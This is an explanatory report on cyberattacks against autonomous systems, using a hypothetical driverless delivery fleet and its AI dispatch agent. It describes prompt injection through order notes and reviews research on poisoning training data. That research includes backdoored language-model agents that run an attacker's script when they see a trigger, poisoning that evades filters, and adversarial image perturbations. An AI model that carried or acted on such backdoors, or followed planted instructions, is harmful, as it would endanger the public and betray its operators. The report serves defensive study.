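# Securing autonomous systems against cyberattack: threats to AI, AI in defence, and security rules that leave room for innovation

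## Autonomous systems and the points at which they can be attacked

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless vans, drones, warehouse robots, and software agents that answer messages, place orders or write and run code. A conventional automated machine, such as a car wash, carries out tasks that its designers fixed beforehand. Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues write in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that autonomous systems differ because they can decide independently and so adapt to changes that nobody foresaw. This independence also removes a safeguard, because no human operator is there to compensate for a malfunction in real time. A malfunctioning van is just as dangerous to a pedestrian in its path whether the cause is a bug or an attack.

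Protecting autonomous systems draws on two fields. Conventional cybersecurity covers the computers, networks, passwords and programs around them, while adversarial machine learning covers attacks on the learned models that make the decisions. Early targets of adversarial machine learning were spam filters, in 2004, and programs that learned to recognise computer worms, in 2006. The field has since grown, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Their taxonomy of attacks and defences, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly meant to give engineers and security specialists a common language.

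### How the learned part comes about

Machine learning means software that picks up patterns from data, with nobody writing out the rules by hand; the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) defines it in roughly those terms. For a driverless van, engineers first collect recordings of streets from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. People then label the recordings: this patch is a cyclist, that one is a stop sign. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the millions or billions, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ a penalty that grows with the size of the error, training looks for

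$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Testers try the trained model on examples held back from training. If it does well enough, the developer deploys it, and it starts to receive unlabelled inputs.

The language models behind software agents go through more stages. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, to predict what comes next, and then fine-tune them on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often gather the data, train the model and build the application. A firm that runs an agent therefore seldom knows much about how its model was made.

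*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a three-part loop that an autonomous vehicle repeats as it drives. Perception combines the sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, planning picks a feasible path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A software agent runs a similar loop on text. The model reads its input and proposes an action, a surrounding program carries out the action, and the result goes into the model's input for the next round.

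### A delivery fleet and its weak points

A hypothetical firm runs 1,000 driverless delivery vans. A cloud server collects the vans' recordings and sends back updated driving software. An AI agent reads customers' orders and messages and dispatches the vans. Real companies already look much like this. Neolix, a Chinese maker of driverless vans, reports more than 16,000 of them in 15 countries, including over 1,200 in Qingdao. It also advertises a system based on large general-purpose AI models that handles order processing, routing and dispatch (Neolix, 2026).

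The firm's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence its system or take something from it, including the preparation of training data before any van is on the road. Contractors label the street recordings, and whoever creates, processes or labels data has direct influence on the resulting model, according to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A bribed labeller could mislabel signs, or plant examples that teach the model to misbehave only when a chosen signal is present. An attacker could tamper with the training data for the agent's language model without bribing anyone, because some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a few of the domains on the list and replace their content.

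The firm also uses parts it did not make. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) counts data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as components of the AI supply chain, any of which may contain a weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe one quite obscure attack that interferes only with the random numbers used in training, and so makes the finished model worse at recognising classes the attacker chooses.

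Whoever controls the update server controls what all 1,000 vans run, so it is probably the firm's most valuable single target. It is also an ordinary computer with ordinary software flaws. The NIST taxonomy deliberately leaves attacks on the platform around a model to conventional cybersecurity, so a firm that worked through that document alone would miss an attack on the update server, which is its worst case.

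An attacker on the street needs no access to the firm. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) divides attacks on the vehicle into altered inputs, tampering with the software pipeline and disruption of the network. Altered inputs include stickers on a road sign and false signals that create a phantom obstacle or hide a real one. Even with several sensors, compromising one can mislead the modules that make decisions, and Vassilev and colleagues report that redundant information from different kinds of input does not by itself make a model harder to fool. Attackers can also target the planner. *$\alpha^3$-SecBench* (2026) includes manipulation of goals, waypoints and constraints in its catalogue of attacks on drones, and this can produce a dangerous route while everything below the planner works correctly. The vans' recordings return to the server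 as material for the next round of training, so somebody who stages scenes at the kerb can also influence the training data.

An attacker can target the dispatch agent through the text it reads. Anyone can place an order, and every order has a field for delivery notes. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, so it may follow a note phrased as a command. The attacker would then have the same access as the agent, in this case to the vans' routes and the customers' addresses.

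### What the attacker wants, can touch and knows

Listing weak points does not tell the firm which ones to worry about. For that it needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The NIST taxonomy supplies the categories. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The vans' perception models fall under predictive AI and the dispatch agent under generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues give both the same three attacker goals and add a fourth for generative systems:

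| Attacker's goal | Against the vans' perception | Against the dispatch agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability: stop or slow the system | Inputs that take so long to process that vans halt | A message that sets off endless work |
| Integrity: make it behave as the attacker wishes | An altered sign that the model misclassifies | An order note that sends a van to the wrong address |
| Privacy: extract secrets | Queries that reveal the model's parameters, or whether a certain recording was in the training data | A message that draws out other customers' addresses |
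| Misuse: get round the owner's restrictions | No such category | A user coaxes out content that the firm has blocked |

The attacker's access matters as much. In the training formula, an attacker who controls the training data changes some of the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, which changes the $\theta$ that training produces. An attacker who controls the model rewrites $\theta$ directly. The person with the stickers leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for an $x$ on which $f_\theta$ goes wrong. Others can only send queries and see the answers, which is enough for many attacks on privacy. For generative systems, NIST adds control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will read later. A backdoor requires more access than most attacks on a predictive model, because the attacker has to plant the signal in the training data and then present it again on the road.

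Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, they know almost nothing and use the system as any customer could. Gray-box attacks lie between. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong, but researchers adopt them to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. The assumptions are also more realistic for a delivery firm than they seem, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. If the firm announces which downloadable model its agent is based on, an attacker can practise on a copy. NCSC warns against publishing this kind of detail without weighing the risk.

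The taxonomy reports a case in which a commercial detector of phishing pages passed 4,600 samples that it was unsure about to human analysts. Researchers found 100 among them that attackers had altered to evade the detector by cropping, masking and blurring, crude methods that required no mathematics. The sample would not include pages that fooled the detector completely, so although it is good evidence that attackers use crude methods, it is weak evidence that they don't use more sophisticated ones.

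### Why a learned model is harder to secure than a program

Securing ordinary software depends on understanding how it works, so that its owner can test for weaknesses and then fix or accept them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes an NCSC researcher who says this is hard to do with machine learning.

A model's behaviour comes from the data it was trained on. When an autonomous van misreads a sign, reading the code that runs the model will not reveal the error, because that code is short and correct. The error is spread across the model's parameters, all of which depend on the whole training set.

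Developers cannot patch a fault in a trained model line by line. When an ordinary program fails to check the length of an input, an engineer adds the check and can usually show that the flaw is fixed. To correct a model, the developer gathers more examples, retrains it and measures whether the error has become rarer, and the new parameters may do worse elsewhere. For some weaknesses, there is no place to make a repair. Filters and extra training can make an agent less likely to follow instructions in a customer's message, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

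An autonomous van's model takes its input from an open world, so that input cannot be checked the way a web form checks a date for letters. No one can list every valid street scene, and a van that rejected every unfamiliar scene would be unusable. Anyone who can alter the scene can therefore alter the input, in any way that passers-by would not notice.

Ordinary software is not in good order either, but its makers are much better placed to deal with a flaw once somebody finds it.

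### How far the known defences go

Modern cryptographic methods often come with proofs that they are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no equivalent, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and these defences often fail later. The taxonomy describes how two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting doctored inputs, and how another group broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence in place. Detecting a doctored input is also as hard as classifying it correctly.

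NIST names three defences against altered inputs that have held up, all of them computationally demanding. Adversarial training adds altered examples with correct labels to the training set, which takes more computing time and usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most likely answer across many noisy copies of an input. It can guarantee that small changes to the input won't change that answer, but typically only for some inputs. Formal verification proves properties of the model mathematically, but still requires too much computation for large models.

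The result for language models is more discouraging. If a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, prompts exist that will trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rare without removing it leaves the model vulnerable. Attackers would still have to find those prompts. Vassilev and colleagues therefore still recommend testing by simulated attack, which can raise the effort beyond what most attackers will spend, but they advise organisations not to rely on it alone. For agents, they advise assuming that planted instructions will sometimes succeed and limiting the damage. In the delivery firm, the model that reads customers' notes could have no power to move vans, and could pass on only an address in a fixed format. According to Digital Watch's summary, *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, a later NCSC paper reaches a similar conclusion,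 finding that standard security controls remain the foundation and that the dedicated defences models need are often neither mature nor widely deployed.

### Who pays

These precautions take money and time. The firm has to vet its labellers, check its suppliers, attack its own models before each release, and sometimes accept a less accurate model or a later launch. NCSC admits that security by design requires significant resources throughout a system's life and argues that it avoids costly redesigns later. That is plausible, but the guidance gives no figures. Hamad and colleagues would also remove features and connections that are not strictly necessary, which would cost the firm whatever those features earned.

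Insecurity can hurt people who are neither owners nor customers of a firm, such as a cyclist hit by a hijacked van, so the firm's owners cannot be left to decide alone how much risk to accept. Customers are also badly placed to protect themselves, because they cannot inspect the systems they depend on. In late 2024 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* and the hacker group Chaos Computer Club revealed that Volkswagen's software subsidiary CARIAD had left data on about 800,000 customers exposed, including months of detailed location records. Some of the cars probably belonged to people connected with intelligence services. Pinsent Masons' *NCSC chief calls for secure AI by design* reports a speech in which Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, argued that individual users should not have to carry the risk alone and that developers cannot count on adding security later.

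The CARIAD case also poses a problem for regulators, because the company would probably have satisfied a rule that required a security policy and a training programme. It had called security its top priority in 2021 and had worked with a specialist firm to train its developers, and Hamad and colleagues see no sign that it was more careless than its peers. NIST's taxonomy does not settle what a rule should require instead, since it is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Regulators still have to decide which requirements would prevent enough harm to people outside the firm to justify the money and months that developers would spend meeting them.

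## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The van firm is exposed because much of its training data comes from people and places it does not control. Some poisoners only want to make a model worse. For instance, false traffic data can lead vehicles to choose bad routes, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The firm has a fair chance of noticing this, since a worse model usually scores worse in tests. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. It is harder to find because the model otherwise does its job about as well as a clean one.

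### How an attacker gets material into the data

Developers of language models collect most of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) mentions two cheap ways to exploit this. In a "split-view" attack, the attacker buys domains on a dataset's list, as described above. In "frontrunning", the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before somebody takes a snapshot of it. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer undoes it within minutes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

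Contractors have more control because they supply the answers as well as the examples. People who label images for an object detector draw a box around each object. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes attackers who add a trigger pattern to some images and alter the boxes so that the detector misses the objects they chose. Developers also use contractors to gather example answers for fine-tuning language models. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate such a workforce, but say researchers have studied this route less.

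The vans' own recordings are a third way in. An attacker who intercepts the connection between van and server can alter camera or lidar data on the way. Staging scenes at the kerb is easier but gives much less control. If somebody puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign and the vans film it, an honest labeller will still mark it as a stop sign, and training will teach the model to ignore yellow stickers. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker will usually need some influence over the labels as well. (Intrusion detectors that learn from network traffic can be poisoned too.)

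### How training binds a trigger to a behaviour

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian or another class. The attacker cannot see the firm's model but can alter a small share of its training images and labels. The attacker first trains a substitute model on similar images and uses it to search for a trigger pattern that a model will learn easily. The attacker then picks two classes that the substitute represents as similar, because a model confuses these more readily, adds the trigger to some images and relabels the relevant pixels. Once the firm deploys its model, the attacker can print the pattern as a sticker and put it up in the street.

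If $T(x)$ is an image with the trigger added and $y^t$ the false label, the firm is now unknowingly minimising

$$\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\, y^t_j\big).$$

To make the second sum small, the model has to learn something that predicts the false labels, and the trigger is the one thing the poisoned images share. The first sum keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary images as it was. Reducing one sum hardly interferes with reducing the other, because clean images do not contain the trigger and so never show it with a correct label.

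An attacker can choose quite precisely which errors a model makes. Zhang and colleagues made models label pedestrians as vehicles, vehicles as road, and pavement as road, and report cars that were not there. Some of their backdoors require a condition as well as the trigger. For example, a model overlooks a car only if it carries the sticker and is red. They trained about 500 models, and six existing defences did not reliably stop the attacks.

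Some driving models learn from unlabelled video by predicting the next frames, so checking human labels would not protect them. The attack in *BadDreamer* (2026) alters the four frames the model observes to show an oncoming rider linked to the trigger, but leaves the four frames it must predict unchanged. Because the rider is missing from those later frames, the model learns that such riders vanish and predicts a clear road.

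Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because, if no held-out example contains the trigger, they measure only the first sum. Poisoning barely changes the scores. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest poisoned language models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure the danger of poisoned data to large language models by the percentage of training text an attacker must control. If an attacker needs to control 0.1%, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes more than anyone could plant. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and several other institutions, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

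The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, the trigger phrase, and then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever it met the trigger.

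The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The largest model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training data was

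$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, and the attack worked about equally well. An attacker therefore does not need more documents to poison a larger model, at least within this range of sizes. Developers of larger models also collect data from more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

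In a second experiment with a subtler backdoor, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI offers its customers. There the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, passed 80% at somewhere between 50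 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results, with $n$ examples of which $\beta$ are poisoned, is

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

Diluting the poisoned examples with more data helps little. Solving for $\beta$ at a fixed success rate shows that going from $n = 1{,}000$ to $n = 100{,}000$ raises the required number by $\ln(\ln 50{,}000 / \ln 500)/\ln(1/0.9)$, or about five examples. The formula is only a fit, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different one. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a separate result in the same range, with a success rate above 90% after poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%).

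Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples cut it substantially in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the simulated safety training overstates how well a real developer would do, because it trains directly against the attacker's chosen behaviour, which the developer would not know.

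The study has limits. Its main experiment tested a backdoor that makes models output gibberish, which is a nuisance and probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the study did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the full process of turning a raw model into a product. That last gap matters most for a delivery firm, because its dispatch agent is a finished product.

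### Backdoors that run commands

Hu and colleagues tested that gap in October 2026. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned 0.1% of it. In later training stages, they used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

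They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which occurs naturally on that company's computers. They allowed the agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. On ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the command.

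The way the poisoned documents were written also made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change. For the file-path trigger, the imitations reached only 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose. The prose is also harder to spot when filtering data.

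These figures do not mean that 250 documents could hijack a dispatch agent. The 0.1% dose is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run with the rare string as the trigger. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger at that dose. With the file-path trigger, success rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, so a larger agent may need less poison, but tests on models this small cannot confirm that.

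Later clean training had almost no effect here. The file-path backdoor stood at 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% at the end. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, however, clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. The most likely reason is that that backdoor affected how the model handled harmful requests, which preference training covers. Hu and colleagues also trained on safety preferences, but their backdoor was a rule about file paths, which such examples are unlikely to contradict. If that is right, a developer cannot count on general safety training to remove a backdoor in behaviour that the training does not cover.

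### Filtering the data

A developer's first chance to stop an attack is before training, by checking the data's provenance and filtering it. Knowing where each piece of data came from lets the developer prefer trusted sources and drop anonymous ones. Filtering means searching the data itself for anything suspicious. Both measures help even when imperfect, but a filter would have to be nearly flawless to make the attack impractical. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500, which is still not many.

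Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned training data in a way that filters can hardly detect. They instructed one language model to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, with answers such as "59°" for 15 °C in Fahrenheit. Yet models fine-tuned on this data named the target as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean data, even when the model that wrote the answers came from a different company.

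The researchers tested 11 defences on the data. Several assumed far more knowledge than a real defender has. In one, the researchers told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The filters based on word frequencies and on a judging model flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as of clean ones. The same kinds of filter caught all the poison in several older attacks, so they were not simply bad filters. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the United Kingdom as the target, the attack's success rate was 50% without a real defence, 56% after the fully informed filter and 44% after another model paraphrased every answer.

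Paraphrasing worked better in other cases, cutting the rate for Ronald Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24% and for Stalin in GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison eliminated the Stalin attack but left the rates for the other three attacks at 34% to 56%.

The more important limit is how much of the training data the attacker must control. In most of the experiments all the training examples were poisoned, and when Draganov and colleagues diluted them, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered. The method is therefore available to a contractor who supplies an entire fine-tuning dataset, but not to an attacker who slips a few hundred pages into a web crawl. Buying data from several unconnected suppliers should weaken the attack, although the study did not test this defence.

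The researchers also made a triggered version, in which mentions of Reagan made models favour Catholicism, and it survived the informed filter and the paraphrasing too. Auditing the finished model worked better on the untriggered attack. With direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judging model flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned model and 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Such questions were much less effective against the triggered version.

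### Inspecting the trained model

A firm that downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available, has no training data to filter, so it can only examine the model itself. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on about 800 models with known backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in these tests has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

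The method that worked best was a crude ranking of possible triggers. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to search for a trigger, never found it. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make almost any model misbehave.

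Half is a generous figure because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted it in the position where it had appeared in training. The search takes 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million prompts for a trigger of one token. Testing every pair of tokens from the same list would take about 86 billion. One group of backdoors in the collection has no trigger word, and the model turns hostile whenever a particular person comes up. Rankings can also mislead. In one model the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also set off the bad behaviour. In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

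Hughes and colleagues found two further signs of tampering. Triggers tended to lower a measure of how strongly the input affects the parameters behind the behaviour, while jailbreaks mostly did not, so the measure could help distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% in some backdoored models, while scores on other benchmarks shifted by about 2.5% or less. The researchers detected the TruthfulQA shift by comparing each model with a clean twin, which the defender in their scenario does not have. A firm that fine-tunes a model itself could train such a twin on data it trusts.

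A cleverer attacker might try to make a trigger impossible to find, just as nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this cannot happen when the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. The proof is short. Let $S$ be the attacker's set of labelled examples, and let $B$ check whether a model misbehaves on an input $x$. Then

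$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

predicts whether $x$ is a trigger, with the same error rate as the backdoor itself. In other words, planting the rule by poisoning is already a way of learning it. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too, and a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters support this. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of 16 input numbers, the backdoor followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers in a way that resembles a cryptographic problem, the backdoor and the defender both had about 50% accuracy, which is chance. In that case, the poisoned model had memorised many of its training examples without learning the rule.

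The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and a firm has none before the first incident. The accuracies above come from 10,000 poisoned triggers; with 100, the defender scored between 51% and 59%. A trigger that is a simple fixed phrase should need far fewer examples, but the first few hijacked deliveries would not reveal a complicated rule. Kaneko also shows that an existing tool for guessing triggers can supply the examples, as long as the rule requires no more than about eight separate strings to appear together. The proof does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into a model file, which is a problem of compromised suppliers.

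### Removing a backdoor

Once the defender knows the trigger, removal is in fairly good shape. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, present a method called NEEDLE that edits the model's parameters without any further training. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and average its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The difference gives a direction $b$ that stands for the backdoor. Simply deleting $b$ also damages the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the two overlap. So they collect four directions linked to refusal in a matrix $R$, take the part of $b$ that lies outside them, and change each layer's output matrix $W$:

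$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

Since $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, the new matrix satisfies $b^\top W' = 0$, so the layer can no longer write along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same because $R^\top u = 0$. A second, smaller correction handles the drift that edits to earlier layers cause.

Kim and colleagues compared this with four other defences on 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, averaging over six attacks:

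| Defence | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability change, Gemma | Capability change, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% | | |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
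| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps neighbouring layers consistent) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX (suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |

NEEDLE did worst, at 15.5% on Qwen, against a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, as one would expect from a method built to protect refusal. Plain fine-tuning on clean data, the remedy most firms would try first, left about two thirds of the attacks working.

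*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a way to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. The defender plants four harmless backdoors during training, so that the model comes to treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's similarly. The defender then trains them all away with 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. The method cut the success rate of attacks that made Llama 2 abusive from between 84% and 96% to under 1%. On Qwen3-8B the rate fell just as far, but the model followed only 77% to 81% of instructions correctly, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model. The tests used attacks that poisoned 20% of the data, so it is unclear how well the method works when only a few hundred documents are poisoned. Only somebody who controls the fine-tuning can use it.

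Removing parts of the model is less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other, the success rate of attacks on refusal fell from about 21% to 10%, but general knowledge scores also fell by about a quarter. Removing 90% of the parameters made a backdoor that gave models a negative tone more active.

### What the van firm can check for itself

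The firm has most control over its perception models, because it collects and labels that data itself. It can record who supplied and labelled every clip, and sign recordings inside the van so that nobody can alter them unnoticed on the way to the server. It can also send a sample of clips to two independent contractors and compare their labels. A bribed labeller's false labels would then show up as disagreements, unless the clips fell outside the sample or the other contractor mislabelled them in the same way. None of these checks requires the firm to guess the trigger, which matters because test drives cannot cover every possible sticker.

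If the dispatch agent runs on an open-weight model, the firm can search for one-token triggers, train a clean twin for comparison when it fine-tunes, and keep a small set of examples that its own staff have checked. It cannot examine the web text that the model's developer used. The developer may not know what is in that text either, since 420,000 tokens in 260 billion are easy to overlook. If the firm can reach the model only through a supplier's service, it does not have the parameters, so it cannot edit them or measure their response to a suspected trigger. It can send prompts and look at the answers, but otherwise it has to rely on what the supplier tells it.

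Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what a backdoored agent can do by checking commands before they run, allowing only approved ones, and asking a person to confirm the risky ones, because the agent eventually has to issue a command, whatever the trigger is. This works for an agent that downloads a strange script, but less well for a backdoor in a self-driving van's perception, because a van trained to overlook a cyclist issues an ordinary command to drive on.

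## Inputs altered to fool perception

An attacker with no access to a model's training data can still cause errors by deliberately altering its inputs. These are called adversarial inputs. For a van's camera, one could be a stop sign with a few carefully designed stickers. Similar tricks work against software that detects network intrusions, and against lidar and satellite positioning, where the attacker falsifies the measurement itself. Written commands held up to a camera are a different problem, because the model reads the text correctly and then follows it as an instruction.

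### Finding the change

Take a photograph $x$ of a stop sign with the correct label $y$. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that makes the model's penalty $L$ as large as possible while staying within a size limit $e$:

$$\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le e} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\, y\big).$$

The attacker alters the picture to increase the same penalty that training reduces by adjusting $\theta$. The limit $e$ ensures that a person would still see an ordinary stop sign. Researchers usually cap either the largest change to any single pixel value or the length of $d$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

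The attacker's main tool is the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the penalty rises as that value goes up. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full $e$ in the direction that raises the penalty:

$$d = e \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big).$$

The penalty rises by roughly $e$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A faint change can do so much damage because that sum has a great many terms. A colour picture of 200 × 200 pixels contains 120,000 values. Suppose the gradient's absolute values average 0.001 and $e$ is 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The penalty then rises by about 0.03 × 120,000 × 0.001 = 3.6. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, that rise cuts the probability of "stop sign" from 95% to less than 3%.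 Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects on the penalty mostly cancel out.

This estimate is good only near the original picture, since the gradient changes along the way. The repeated form of the attack, projected gradient descent, takes small steps of size $a$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever the picture leaves the permitted range, an operation written $\Pi$ pulls it back:

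$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + a \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_k),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

It takes more computing than the single step and usually finds a more damaging change.

Both methods require the model's parameters. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the outputs can estimate the gradient from how the outputs change, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker on the street cannot query the model in a passing van, so they mostly rely on transfer. They build the altered input using their own model and hope that it also works on the van's. It may, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

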